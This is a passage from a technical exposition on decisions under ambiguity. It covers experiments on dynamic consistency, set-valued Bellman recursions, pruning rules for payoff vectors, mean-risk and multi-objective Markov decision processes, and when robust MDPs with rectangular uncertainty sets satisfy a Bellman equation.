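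Once green is ruled out, both questions become a choice between yellow and blue. Someone who ignores what can no longer happen should give the same answer to both. But an ambiguity-averse person who initially chose yellow in one question and "blue or green" in the other has to give different answers to stick to their plans, so they cannot also ignore what can no longer happen.

After excluding six people who had no preference in at least one question, Dominiak and colleagues classified 46 of the remaining 84 as ambiguity averse. Of these, 35 ignored the lost branch and broke their plan, six kept to their plan, and five did neither. Random answers would put about half of people in the first group and a quarter in the second, because two of the four possible pairs of answers count as ignoring the lost branch and only one counts as keeping to the plan. The 35 are well above half of the 46, and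 the six are below a quarter. Some of the choices were probably mistakes, since eight of the 32 people whom the first two questions classified as ambiguity neutral also neither ignored the lost branch nor kept to their plan.

The answers also show how people updated. Among the 35 who ignored the lost branch, 83% preferred yellow, which fits updating every prior and then taking the worst case. The rest preferred blue, which fits keeping only the priors that make "not green" most likely, those under which all 20 unknown balls are blue.

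The Mannheim participants only imagined the news. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*, gave people real news in a design very close to the coin-and-urn tree. A bag held 200 numbered cards, of which 66 were red and the rest blue or yellow. Another participant had secretly chosen the mix of colours, which was the same among odd and even cards. The 157 subjects in Rotterdam chose one colour to bet on if the drawn card was odd and one if it was even, for a prize of 10 euros. Betting on blue in one case and yellow in the other guaranteed 67 winning cards, compared with 66 for betting on red in both. The participant who had filled the bag then announced whether the drawn card was odd or even, and the subjects chose again.

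Fifty-one subjects showed ambiguity aversion in separate questions about a similar bag. Of these, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated consequentialism. Another 18 of the 51 counted as dynamically consistent because they chose red from the start and stayed with it, although the hedge had one more winning card. Bleichrodt and colleagues think many of them took a shortcut, because red is easy to recognise as safe and the hedge takes some thought. Without these 18, nine of the 51 were dynamically consistent, close to the six of 46 in Mannheim.

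Of the ambiguity-averse subjects who chose the hedge, 17 switched to red after the announcement and only four kept their colour. Resolute choice was therefore rare, even though switching lowered the expected payoff. The loss was only about 5 cents, however, and people might stick to a plan more often if leaving it cost them more.

Bleichrodt and colleagues also let subjects choose their own winning colours, to remove any suspicion that the bets were rigged against them. About a third were still ambiguity averse. This weakens the idea that people seriously suspect the experimenter, though Al-Najjar and Weinstein could reply that a habit can persist where it makes no sense.

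Subjects in Rotterdam did not know in advance that they would choose a second time, so those who switched may have been naive, or they may have been willing to plan around the switch had they expected it. No subject in either experiment could turn down the news or pay to have the red bet removed, choices that would have revealed a consistent planner.

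## Can a Bellman equation be written for sets of payoff vectors?

In the coin-and-urn tree, folding back maxmin scores did not find the best plan for someone who can commit. After heads, it replaced two available bets with the single number 0.3, which discarded the bet on black. Backward calculation finds the commitment value if it keeps the payoff vectors and scores them only at the start of the tree.

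### Folding back sets

For any point $h$ in the tree, let $F(h)$ be the set of payoff vectors that the decision maker can still achieve from there, with entries only for the terminal states that are still possible. At an endpoint, $F(h)$ contains one vector, which has the final payoff in every entry. At a decision node with actions $a$ leading to points $h_a$, and at a chance node with events $A_1, \dots, A_k$ leading to points $h_1, \dots, h_k$,

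$$F(h) = \bigcup_{a \in A(h)} F(h_a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad F(h) = \big\{(f_1, \dots, f_k) : f_j \in F(h_j) \text{ for every } j\big\}.$$

Here $(f_1, \dots, f_k)$ is the vector that pays according to $f_j$ if $A_j$ happens.

Backward induction shows that these sets contain exactly the vectors of the available strategies. The claim is obvious at the endpoints. A strategy from a decision node names an action $a$ and continues with a strategy from $h_a$, so its vector is in $F(h_a)$, and every vector in $F(h_a)$ arises this way. A strategy from a chance node consists of one strategy for each branch, and the choice on one branch doesn't restrict the choice on another, so its vector is one of the combinations, and every combination belongs to some strategy. The commitment value at the root $h_0$ under any score $I$ is therefore the maximum of $I(f)$ over $F(h_0)$. This proof puts no condition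 on $I$, whereas the proof for recursive utility needed a monotone certainty equivalent.

In the coin-and-urn tree the vectors can be shortened. The coin is fair and unrelated to the urn, so averaging the heads and tails payoffs for each colour leaves the expected payoff under every prior unchanged. Over (red, black, yellow), the vectors after heads are $(1-\varepsilon, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$, and after tails they are $(1-\varepsilon, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$. Averaging each pair gives four vectors at the root:

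$$(1-\varepsilon,\, 0,\, 0), \quad \big(\tfrac{1-\varepsilon}{2},\, \tfrac12,\, 0\big), \quad \big(\tfrac{1-\varepsilon}{2},\, 0,\, \tfrac12\big), \quad \big(0,\, \tfrac12,\, \tfrac12\big).$$

The maxmin scores are $(1-\varepsilon)/3$, $(1-\varepsilon)/6$, $(1-\varepsilon)/6$ and $1/3$. The last is the highest, and it belongs to the plan "black after heads, yellow after tails", which was discarded when we folded back numbers instead of vectors.

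The recursion doesn't make the plan any easier to carry out, so the person still needs McClennen's resolve or some way of binding themselves.

### Which vectors can be dropped early

Without pruning, the set at the root lists every strategy, so the method saves work only if some vectors can be dropped earlier. If the score is monotone, a vector can always be dropped when another available vector has at least as high a payoff in every state. Fargier and colleagues use a stronger test for maxmin, dropping $f$ if some available $g$ has at least as high an expected payoff under every prior. This is safe because, under any prior $p$, the expected payoff of a whole plan is $p(A_j)\,\mathbb{E}_p[f \mid A_j]$ plus terms from the other branches. Replacing $f$ with $g$ cannot lower this sum for any $p$, so it cannot lower the minimum either. The same argument covers variational and smooth scores, which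 also depend on a plan only through its expected payoffs under the priors.

Pruning by maxmin score is unsafe because the worst prior for part of a plan may not be the worst for the whole plan. After heads, black has the lower maxmin score, but it is worth 2/3 if the urn has no yellow balls. Neither bet dominates the other, so both must be kept. Folding back numbers selects betting on red both times. At the root, the hedge beats that strategy under every prior, and none of the other three strategies is dominated.

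Huntley and Troffaes asked which rules for choosing among payoff vectors give the same final answer whether they are applied once to the full list of strategies or at each node to the vectors that have survived so far. They assumed that every prior gives every state positive probability.

| Rule | A vector survives if | Same answer from every tree? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | no other vector has a higher expected payoff under every prior | Yes |
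| E-admissibility | it has the highest expected payoff under at least one prior | Yes |
| Interval dominance | no other vector's lowest expected payoff exceeds its highest | No |
| Maxmin | no other vector has a higher lowest expected payoff | No |

Their theorem gives four conditions that a rule must meet for the two procedures to agree on every tree. Two of them amount to path independence, meaning that choosing from a large set gives the same result as splitting it up, choosing from each part, and then choosing among the winners. The third is that the rule should normally accept or reject two vectors together if they agree in every state still possible. The fourth condition causes trouble. It requires that if the rule rejects a vector at a node, it also rejects that vector after a fixed plan for the other branches is attached.

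Maxmin violates the fourth condition in the coin-and-urn tree, since it rejects black after heads but accepts black once yellow after tails is attached. Interval dominance fails more mildly. Suppose a fair coin is tossed and an unrelated event $E$ has a probability between 1/4 and 3/4. After heads, the person can have a sure 1, or 3.5 if $E$ happens and 1.5 if not. The second option has an expected value between 2 and 3, so interval dominance drops the sure 1. Now attach a gamble after tails that pays 4 if $E$ happens and nothing otherwise. The two full plans are worth 1 to 2 and 1.5 to 3. These ranges overlap, so the rule keeps both, even though the second plan pays more after heads whether or not $E$ happens.

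For the walker in the Lake District, Huntley and Troffaes put 90% of the weight on the earlier probabilities and allow any distribution for the other 10%. Under maximality the walker should still follow a forecast once they have it, so only one of the four plans that buy the paper survives to the root, where it is compared with the two plans that don't. If the paper costs less than 0.58, the walker should buy it. Above 1.58 they should not, and both taking and leaving the waterproof are acceptable. At prices in between, including the price of 1 used earlier, all three plans are acceptable. With known probabilities there was a single threshold, at 1.2.

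A rule that fails the test can still be useful for pruning. Interval dominance takes little computation, because it needs two numbers for each vector instead of a comparison of every pair, and it never drops a vector that maximality would keep. Huntley and Troffaes prove that pruning with it throughout the tree and then applying maximality once at the root gives exactly the maximal strategies. Fargier and colleagues similarly fold back the non-dominated vectors and apply maxmin only to those that reach the root.

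E-admissibility passes the test itself, but it would be the wrong filter for that purpose. Suppose an event has a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and a person can bet on it, bet against it, or take a sure 0.4. Each bet has a prize of 1. Maxmin selects the sure 0.4, but E-admissibility drops it, since one of the two bets is worth at least 0.5 under any prior. The filter becomes safe if the person may toss a coin to choose between the bets, because that guarantees an expected payoff of 0.5.

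### Carrying two numbers instead of one

Payoff vectors can be long, but many objectives depend on only a few numbers for each strategy. The midpoint rule, for example, depends only on the lowest and highest payoffs. Applied one step at a time, it gave the vector (8, 4, 0, 6) a score of 4.5 instead of 4. If we carry the lowest and highest payoffs back separately, we get (4, 8) after an up move, (0, 6) after a down move and (0, 8) at the start, and the midpoint of (0, 8) is the correct score of 4. The midpoint rule is a simple case of the Hurwicz criterion, which takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected payoffs over a prior set. Jeantet and Spanjaard, in *Optimizing the Hurwicz criterion in decision trees with imprecise probabilities*, optimise it by folding back two criteria at once when the prior set is rectangular.

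For the bent coin, the recursion should track the expected payoff under each candidate bias, here taken to be 0.4 and 0.6. After a down move, the gamble between 0 and 6 is worth (3.6, 2.4) and the sure 3 is worth (3, 3), so neither dominates. At the start, keeping the gamble gives (4.4, 4.8) and swapping gives (4.04, 5.04). The smaller entry in each pair is the maxmin score found earlier, so keeping the gamble is still the best plan. The prior set isn't rectangular, but the recursion still works because each entry follows the law of iterated expectations under its own model.

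Taking the minimum last matters. In *Vector-valued robust stochastic control*, Cialenco and Kováčová (2024) study a controller who faces several kinds of loss and an unknown model, and who takes the worst case of each kind separately. If one model gives losses of (1, 3) and another gives (3, 1), the worst case is (3, 3), which neither model produces. Because these worst-case vectors no longer show which losses occur together under a single model, sets of them satisfy the full Bellman principle only under a version of rectangularity. Without it, they prove a weaker principle, which relates the sets at successive dates by inclusions.

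Mean–variance preferences need the mean and the mean square. A decision maker uses the earlier rule, which subtracts a twentieth of the variance from the mean, and can now swap the gamble after a down move for a sure 2.6. The pairs of mean and mean square after a down move are (3, 18) for the gamble and (2.6, 6.76) for the sure amount, and the pair after an up move is (6, 40). Averaging over the two moves gives (4.5, 29) with the gamble and (4.3, 23.38) with the sure amount. The rule values these at 4.0625 and 4.0555, so the best plan at the start keeps the gamble. Someone who applied the rule only after the down move would value the gamble at 2.55 and take the sure 2.6.

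Karnam, Ma and Zhang (2016), in *Dynamic Approaches for Some Time Inconsistent Problems*, treat a large class of continuous-time problems this way. Their reachable set contains every pair, or longer list, of payoffs that some strategy can attain. The reachable sets at different dates satisfy a dynamic programming principle even when the scalar problem does not. The original objective then has to be maximised only once, over the reachable set at the start.

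An extra state variable can sometimes replace the sets. The variance of $f$ is the smallest value of $\mathbb{E}[(f-m)^2]$ over all numbers $m$, so the mean–variance score can be written as

$$\max_m\; \mathbb{E}\Big[f - \tfrac{1}{20}(f-m)^2\Big].$$

For a fixed $m$, this is an ordinary expected payoff with an ordinary Bellman equation, so the only remaining step is to search over $m$. The plan that keeps the gamble has a mean of 4.5. With $m = 4.5$, the gamble is worth 2.44 after a down move and the sure 2.6 is worth 2.42, so the person keeps the gamble. The value of $m$ contains what they need to remember about the branch they did not reach.

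### Mean and risk

An investor who wants a high expected final wealth and a low risk has two objectives from the outset. The usual approach combines them into one number with a fixed weight on risk, and the resulting problem has no Bellman equation. Kováčová and Rudloff (2020), in *Time consistency of the mean-risk problem*, leave the objectives separate. For an investor with wealth $v$ at date $t$, they define the upper image $\mathcal{P}_t(v)$. It contains every pair of negative expected wealth and risk that some portfolio attains, every pair that is worse, and the limits of such pairs. Its boundary contains the efficient frontier, the pairs on which no portfolio can improve in one respect without losing in the other. They prove that

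$$\mathcal{P}_t(v) = \mathrm{cl}\Big\{\big(\mathbb{E}_t[x_1],\, \rho_t(-x_2)\big) \;:\; \psi \text{ costs } v,\;\; (x_1, x_2) \in \mathcal{P}_{t+1}(v')\Big\},$$

where $\psi$ is a permitted portfolio, $v'$ is its value at the next date, $\rho_t$ is the risk measure and cl adds the limits. The proof relies on a risk measure that is itself recursive. Expectation and risk then each have a one-step rule, and only the fixed combination of them lacks one.

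The gain can be large. In one of their examples, an investor starts with 100 and trades a stock and a bond daily for ten years, and the risk measure in this simple market depends only on the worst case. One efficient strategy has an expected final wealth of 145 and a worst case of 94.8. An investor who gives the two objectives equal weight and solves the problem again every day has an expected final wealth of 140.75 and a worst case of 0.20.

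Each efficient strategy is also optimal for a weighted sum at every date, but the weight must change over time. In the ten-year example, the weight on risk rises when the portfolio does badly, because the investor has to protect the floor. Karnam and colleagues find the opposite pattern in a mean–variance example, where the investor must become more averse to variance after gains. Variance penalises wealth far above the mean as well as far below it, so an investor who has made gains has less reason to keep taking risks. Karnam and colleagues had to know the best strategy before they could calculate the changing weight, whereas the set approach gives the weight as part of the solution. İşeri and Zhang (2024), in *Set-valued Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations*, derive a differential equation for the moving boundary of such sets in continuous time and use its solution to construct the weight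 for a mean–variance problem. With only one objective, the set is an interval, and the equation reduces to the standard ones for its two ends.

### Problems that never end

In a tree, each point has only one history. A Markov decision process returns to the same states again and again, and this complicates the recursion. Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process*, consider such a process with several discounted costs, finitely many states and actions, and no last period. A policy here may choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the date and the current state. Its value function $V$ lists the expected costs from each starting state. If $\mathbb{V}^*$ is the set of value functions of all policies, then

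$$\mathbb{V}^* = \Big\{ s \mapsto \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\big(C(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big) \;:\; \pi \text{ a rule for one period},\; V \in \mathbb{V}^* \Big\}.$$

Here $C$ is the vector of costs in one period and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The empty set also satisfies the equation, so the solution isn't unique, but $\mathbb{V}^*$ is the largest bounded solution. Any function $v$ in another bounded solution can be unrolled for $k$ periods into the costs of some policy plus a remainder multiplied by $\gamma^k$. The remainder vanishes as $k$ grows, so $v$ is the value function of a policy and belongs to $\mathbb{V}^*$.

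The elements of $\mathbb{V}^*$ are whole functions because a single policy may not attain values chosen separately for each state. Feinstein and colleagues give an example in which the process moves between states A and B regardless of the action, action $l$ costs (1, 0) and action $r$ costs (0, 1). With $\gamma = 0.9$, always choosing $l$ costs (10, 0) from either state, and always choosing $r$ costs (0, 10). No single policy costs (10, 0) from A and (0, 10) from B, because its actions would have to depend on where the process began. The sets of costs attainable from each state still satisfy a recursion. A policy can combine the separate choices if its later actions depend on the state reached after the first move, and for any one starting state there is a memoryless randomised policy with the same expected costs.

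Randomising matters here in a way it doesn't with a single expected cost. In another of their examples, the only decision is at the start, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ its two options cost (9, 0) and (0, 9). Choosing between them by tossing a coin gives expected costs of (4.5, 4.5). No deterministic policy attains this, and no policy improves on both components.

### How fast the sets grow

The sizes of the sets add in a union and multiply at a chance node. If the decision maker chooses between two actions before every coin toss, a set of $n$ vectors after the toss becomes a set of $2n^2$ vectors before the choice. Starting from a single vector, five rounds give sets of 2, 8, 128, 32,768 and finally 2³¹ vectors, and this last figure is the number of plans counted earlier.

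How much pruning helps depends on the amount of ambiguity. Fargier and colleagues generated random binary trees in which each branch's probability was known only to lie in an interval of a given width. The average number of non-dominated strategies left at the root was:

| Height of tree | Width 0.01 | Width 0.05 | Width 0.1 | Width 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 27 |
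| 8 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 159 |
| 10 | 3 | 29 | 32 | more than 300 |

If decisions and chance events alternate, starting with a decision, a tree of height 10 contains 2³¹ strategies, so even the last figure is a tiny fraction of them. But at that height and the largest width, the program exceeded its 1,000-second limit even with five random variables. The time needed to confirm that one strategy dominates another also rose from less than a hundredth of a second with 14 random variables to 16 seconds with 21. When the prior set was rectangular and the program could fold back single numbers, it solved trees with two million nodes in 43 seconds.

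Short vectors help more reliably, provided the person may randomise. A set of payoff pairs is then a convex polygon, and only its corners need storing. Averaging two convex polygons produces at most as many corners as the two have together, so corner counts add at chance nodes instead of multiplying. Five rounds of choice and toss give at most 4⁵ = 1,024 corners. This bound holds only for pairs, because with three or more entries the counts can multiply again. In the ten-year investment example, the upper image has 477 corners after 2,500 periods.

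Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, find a similar structure when the costs are long-run averages. Each corner of the frontier corresponds to a deterministic policy, and the policies at neighbouring corners differ in exactly one state, so one can move along the frontier by changing one action at a time. In their application, estimating the state of a remote system, this yields the whole frontier without explicitly solving any decision process.

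The state variable can be as much of an obstacle as the size of the sets. The investor's recursion needs an upper image for every possible level of wealth, and there could be infinitely many. Kováčová and Rudloff avoid this by assuming a risk measure that doubles when the stakes double and a ban on short selling (selling borrowed assets). The upper image for wealth $v$ is then $v$ times the one for wealth 1. Their examples also assume that returns are independent and identically distributed, so one small problem per date is enough. To find the trades, the investor picks a point on the first frontier and works forwards, carrying a target pair for expected wealth and risk as an extra state variable. The calculation at each date gives a portfolio and the targets for the next date, and is needed only along the path the market actually takes.

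## Which objectives in Markov decision problems satisfy a Bellman equation?

Carrying sets of payoff vectors through a problem recovers the commitment value, but the sets can become very large. A Bellman equation with one number per state requires much less computation, especially when states recur. For problems with recurring states, researchers now know fairly precisely which cautious objectives satisfy such an equation.

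### Doubtful transition probabilities

A Markov decision problem has the same elements as the Bellman equation in the first section: finitely many states and actions, a payoff $r(s,a,s')$ for each move, a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$. The table $P$ of these probabilities is called the transition kernel, and the decision maker is called the controller. A policy is the controller's strategy. It may depend on the whole history and may choose actions at random.

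In a robust Markov decision problem, the controller knows only that the kernel belongs to an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, and scores each policy by its lowest expected discounted payoff over that set. This is the maxmin objective again, and the obvious candidate for a Bellman equation is

$$v(s) = \max_{\varphi} \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_a \varphi(a) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\big),$$

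where $\varphi(a)$ is the probability with which the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that this equation always has exactly one solution when $\mathcal{P}$ is closed. Changing $v$ by at most $\delta$ in every state changes the right-hand side by at most $\gamma\delta$, so repeated substitution converges. But the solution need not be the commitment value, because the equation picks a worst kernel separately in each state, and $\mathcal{P}$ may not contain a kernel that is worst in all of them.

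Two conditions on $\mathcal{P}$ extend the idea of a rectangular prior set to this setting. The set is state rectangular if choosing the probabilities separately for each state, from any member, always gives a member of the set. It is state-action rectangular if the same holds when we choose separately for each state-action pair, which is a stronger requirement.

A version of an example in Grand-Clément's notes shows the difference. A driver leaves a depot and has to cross a river by a bridge or a tunnel. Exactly one crossing is open, and it is the bridge with probability $p$, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The driver earns 1 for getting across and nothing if the chosen crossing is closed. Either way, the driver is back at the depot two periods later. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a payoff two periods away is multiplied by 0.81.

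The uncertainty only affects what happens at the depot, so the set is state rectangular. It is not state-action rectangular, because a high chance of getting through by the bridge means a low chance of getting through by the tunnel. If the driver takes the bridge with probability $x$, the equation reads

$$v = \max_x \min_p \big\{xp + (1-x)(1-p)\big\} + 0.81\,v.$$

The expression in brackets is linear in $p$, so its minimum is at $p = 0$ or $p = 1$ and equals the smaller of $x$ and $1-x$. The driver does best by tossing a fair coin, which gives $v = 0.5/0.19$, or about 2.63. Always taking the bridge or always taking the tunnel gives 0.

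The smallest state-action rectangular set that contains this one also allows both crossings to be closed, so the coin is useless and the score is 0. In general, the controller never needs to randomise when the set is state-action rectangular, because the worst probabilities for each action don't depend on how often the controller takes the others. The equation therefore simplifies to a maximum over single actions.

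State-action rectangularity is often too pessimistic. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop that orders stock without knowing the distribution of demand. A state-action rectangular set allows demand to be low whenever the shop orders a lot and high whenever it orders little. A state rectangular set can require the distribution of demand to be the same whatever the shop orders.

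When the kernel is known, there is always a best policy that doesn't randomise, but this isn't always true when the kernel is ambiguous. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states, two actions and whole-number payoffs, the best probability for one of the actions is the irrational number $\sqrt{3} - 1$, about 0.73.

### Who moves first, and what each side can see

The minimum over kernels is again the choice of an imaginary opponent, usually called nature. The controller announces a policy, and nature then picks the kernel that is worst for the controller. Under a state rectangular set, nature must fix the transition probabilities for every action before the controller's randomized action is drawn. Under a state-action rectangular set, it can choose them after seeing the action.

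This leaves open how much of the past each player can use. A player with full memory can react to the whole history, a dated player only to the current state and date, and a fixed player only to the current state. If nature is fixed, there is one true transition kernel, which the controller doesn't know. A nature with full memory can model hidden variables, which make the transition probabilities seem to depend on the past.

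Suppose that the bridge is either always open or always closed, so that $p$ is 0 or 1 and never changes. The minimum in the Bellman equation was already at 0 or 1, so its solution is still 2.63. The driver can do much better by tossing a coin to choose a crossing on the first trip, seeing which one is open and using it from then on. That earns 0.5 on the first trip and 1 on every later one, for a total of $0.5 + 0.81/0.19$, or about 4.76, whichever crossing is open. Wang and colleagues use the same structure with payoffs of 1 and −1. The solution of their Bellman equation is 0, while the policy that learns earns $\gamma^3/(1-\gamma^2)$, which is 3.84 for $\gamma = 0.9$.

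If $p$ can take any value between 0 and 1, Nature can fix it at 1/2. Every policy then earns 0.5 per trip, learning from the history no longer helps, and the Bellman value of 2.63 is correct again. Whether the Bellman value is correct therefore depends on whether the set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members.

Wang and colleagues analyze all nine pairings of controller and nature with these kinds of memory, under four sets of assumptions. The table shows where the Bellman equation can give the wrong value.

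| Uncertainty set | Controller | Pairings where the equation can fail |
|---|---|---|
| State-action rectangular | may or may not randomise | none |
| State rectangular, convex | may randomise | none |
| State rectangular, not convex | may randomise | full-memory or dated controller against fixed nature |
| State rectangular, convex or not | may not randomise | the same two, and full-memory controller against dated nature |

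The equation gives the correct value whenever the controller can use no more of the past than nature can. Otherwise it may give too low a value, because it can miss what the controller could gain by remembering more. It never gives too high a value, since a stationary policy that solves it guarantees $v$ even against a nature with full memory.

A controller can do better than the Bellman value without remembering past events. In a three-state example of Wang and colleagues, the transition kernel is one of two and stays fixed over time, and the Bellman equation gives a value of 1. A controller who takes one action in the first period, the other in the second and a constant mixture after that guarantees at least 1.2.

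A controller who may not randomise can sometimes use a chance event in the process in place of a coin. In another of their examples, the process first moves to one of two harmless states with equal probability, then begins a game like the driver's with payoffs of 1 and −1. The Bellman equation gives $-\gamma^3/(1-\gamma^2)$, because nature can defeat any single action every time. But a controller who remembers which harmless state came up can always take one action after the first state and always take the other after the second. A dated nature must make the same choices in both cases, so the average payoff is 0.

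The positive results depend on swapping the maximum and the minimum in the Bellman equation. Wang and colleagues prove that if the swap leaves the solution unchanged, the equation is correct for all nine pairings, and it makes no difference whether the controller or nature commits first. For a closed, convex ambiguity set and a controller who may randomise, the swap is valid by Sion's minimax theorem, because the expression is linear in the controller's probabilities and in nature's. For a state-action rectangular set, the swap is valid even without convexity.

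When the true kernel is fixed and the set is not convex, the best policy may be complicated, but a simple one does nearly as well for a patient controller. The controller tries every action in every state often enough to estimate the kernel, then acts as if the estimate were right. Wang and colleagues prove that the loss per period vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1 if the controller can get from any state to any other under every kernel in the set.

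### The game and the nested formulation

The same equation can be derived without an opponent. Shapiro and Li (2024), in *Distributionally robust stochastic optimal control*, study finite-horizon problems in which a random quantity, such as demand, arrives at each stage with a distribution that doesn't depend on the controller's actions. In their game, the controller acts while nature simultaneously picks the next quantity's distribution from a set that may depend on past quantities. The nested formulation applies the recursive maxmin utility of the earlier sections to a plan the controller has fixed.

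Shapiro and Li show that, for non-randomised plans, the game and the nested formulation have the same dynamic equations, optimal policies and optimal values. But in the game, the random quantity follows the distribution that nature chose. In the nested formulation it follows a reference distribution, and the set of distributions affects only how the controller evaluates the plan.

For example, the two-move gamble (8, 4, 0, 6) had a maxmin score of 3.68 when the probability of an up move could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 at each point. Someone who played it many times would earn 3.68 on average if the probabilities were always the worst in that range. If the moves are fair, they would average 4.5, and 3.68 is just the sure amount they would accept instead of playing. An observer could tell the two cases apart from the payoffs but not from the chosen policy.

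The equivalence does not extend to randomising. In the driver's problem, the nested calculation gives every plan without a coin a score of 0, while the game with a coin has a value of 2.63. For convex sets, and under continuity assumptions that every finite problem meets, Shapiro and Li prove that the controller does not need to randomise exactly when the one-step problem has a saddle point at every stage and state. A saddle point is a pair of choices, one for each side, that are best replies to each other.

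The driver's problem has no saddle point, because the best single crossing guarantees 0 while nature can only limit the driver to 1/2. The inventory problem always has one. The shop can order any amount up to a limit, costs are convex in the stock and the order, and stock changes linearly, so ordering the average of two amounts is never worse than tossing a coin between them.

### Why rectangular sets are the only ones that always work

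Suppose a visitor starts in one of two towns with equal probability and makes no decisions. The visitor earns 1 with probability $p$ in the first town and $1-p$ in the second, where $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1, and the future doesn't count ($\gamma = 0$). Before the starting town is known, the expected payoff is 1/2 whatever $p$ is. But the Bellman equation uses the worst $p$ for each town separately, $p = 0$ in the first and $p = 1$ in the second, so it gives 0 in both. This is the hedge from the coin-and-urn tree, with the starting town in place of the coin.

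Grand-Clément's notes prove that a similar failure occurs for every closed set $\mathcal{P}$ whose convex hull, the set of all mixtures of its members, is not state rectangular. That is, if the Bellman equation gives the true maxmin value over the hull for all payoffs $r(s,a,s')$, all starting distributions and all discount factors below 1, then the hull is state rectangular. The converse follows from the results on convex sets above.

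The proof shows that if the equation is always right, one kernel can do the most damage in every state at once. Take any table of numbers $U(s,a,s')$ and set $\gamma = 0$. For a mixture $x$ of actions in state $s$, let

$$f_s(x) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_a x(a) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, U(s,a,s').$$

The function $f_s$ is concave because it is a minimum of linear functions. There is therefore a hyperplane that touches its graph at the uniform mixture $\bar{x}$ and lies nowhere below it. Let $g_s(a)$ be the hyperplane's slope in the direction of action $a$, and define the payoffs as $r(s,a,s') = U(s,a,s') - g_s(a)$. With these payoffs, the one-step score of a mixture $x$ is $f_s(x) - \sum_a g_s(a)x(a)$, which is highest at $\bar{x}$, so it is optimal to use all actions equally.

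Suppose the process starts in each state with equal probability. The uniform policy scores at least the average of the Bellman values $v(s)$, since a single kernel cannot lower the score more than separate worst kernels for each state could. If the equation is right, no policy scores more than that average, so the uniform policy scores exactly the average. Some single kernel in $\mathcal{P}$ must therefore be worst in every state. The $g_s(a)$ don't depend on the kernel, so this kernel minimises $\sum_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,U(s,a,s')$ in every state $s$. Grand-Clément calls this property simultaneous solvability.

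Because one kernel is worst in every state, the lowest total of $P$ times $U$ over $\mathcal{P}$ equals the lowest total over all kernels formed by combining members of $\mathcal{P}$ state by state. This holds for every table $U$, so the hull of $\mathcal{P}$ contains all these kernels, by the same argument as for rectangular prior sets.

The theorem is about the convex hull because adding a point inside a set's hull does not change the minimum. With two states and one action, a kernel is a point in a square, and the set of the square's four corners is rectangular. Adding the centre makes the set non-rectangular, because no member combines one coordinate of the centre with one of a corner, but the minima and the hull stay the same.

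Grand-Clément proves a matching result for controllers who take one action at a time. If the equation with a maximum over single actions holds in all cases, the hull is state-action rectangular. A third result covers closed convex sets with at least two states and two actions. If, for every choice of payoffs and discount factor, some policy is best from every starting distribution, then the set is state rectangular.

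These theorems require the Bellman equation to hold for all payoffs, so it may still hold in a particular problem with a non-rectangular set. Grand-Clément also points out that several non-rectangular models keep good properties if payoffs depend only on the state and action, whereas the proof uses payoffs that depend on the next state.

Without rectangularity, evaluating even one fixed policy can be hard, as it was in decision trees with linked events. Grand-Clément adapts a proof in which the controller has no choices, the payoff is 1 in a home state and 0 elsewhere, and the possible moves form a network. The uncertainty set contains every kernel that follows the network and whose probabilities of moving into each state, like those of moving out, add up to 1. Nature chooses the kernel that keeps the process away from home for as long as possible, and the lowest possible value comes from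 a tour that visits every state once before returning. Deciding whether the policy's value is this low means deciding whether such a tour exists, which is NP-hard. When the set is state rectangular, nature's problem for a fixed policy is itself a Markov decision problem, in which the action in each state is a choice of transition probabilities.

### Scoring a random kernel

Taking the minimum is one way to be cautious about an uncertain kernel. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) keep the rectangular structure and ask which other rules could replace the minimum. They treat the kernel as a random object $\tilde{P}$ with a known distribution. A policy's expected discounted payoff depends on the kernel, so it is also random. They evaluate it with a risk measure $\rho$, a rule that turns a random number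 into a single score.

There are two versions of the model. The kernel can be fixed, so that one draw at the start applies for ever, or redrawn independently each period. The Bellman equation for a policy $\pi$ that always acts the same way in the same state is

$$V(s) = \rho\Big(\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} \tilde{P}(s' \mid s,a)\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big)\Big),$$

and the equation for the best policy has a maximum over $\pi$ in front. Benyamine and colleagues ask for which $\rho$ the true scores satisfy these equations in every process where the transitions from different states are independent random objects and the possible kernels form a convex set. They include these two restrictions because the worst-case rule itself would fail without them.

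The expected return, averaged over possible kernels, does not satisfy the Bellman equation if the kernel is fixed. In an example from Benyamine and colleagues, a process pays 1 in every period that begins in the start state. It stays there with probability $X$ and otherwise ends. The discount factor is 1/2 and $X$ is uniform on $[0,1]$. If $X$ is fixed, the expected return is $1/(1 - X/2)$, which averages $2\ln 2$, about 1.386. Putting this average into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation gives 1.347 instead. The solution is 4/3, which is the correct value if $X$ is redrawn each period.

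When $X$ is fixed, surviving the first period is evidence that $X$ is high, so the chance of surviving a second one is above 1/2. The equation leaves this out because it has one value per state and doesn't record what the process has revealed. For the bent coin, the remedy was to add the updated weights on the models to the state. Without such an addition, finding the best average score is NP-hard for fixed kernels, even if there are only two of them, while dynamic programming is efficient for redrawn kernels.

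### Only three rules survive

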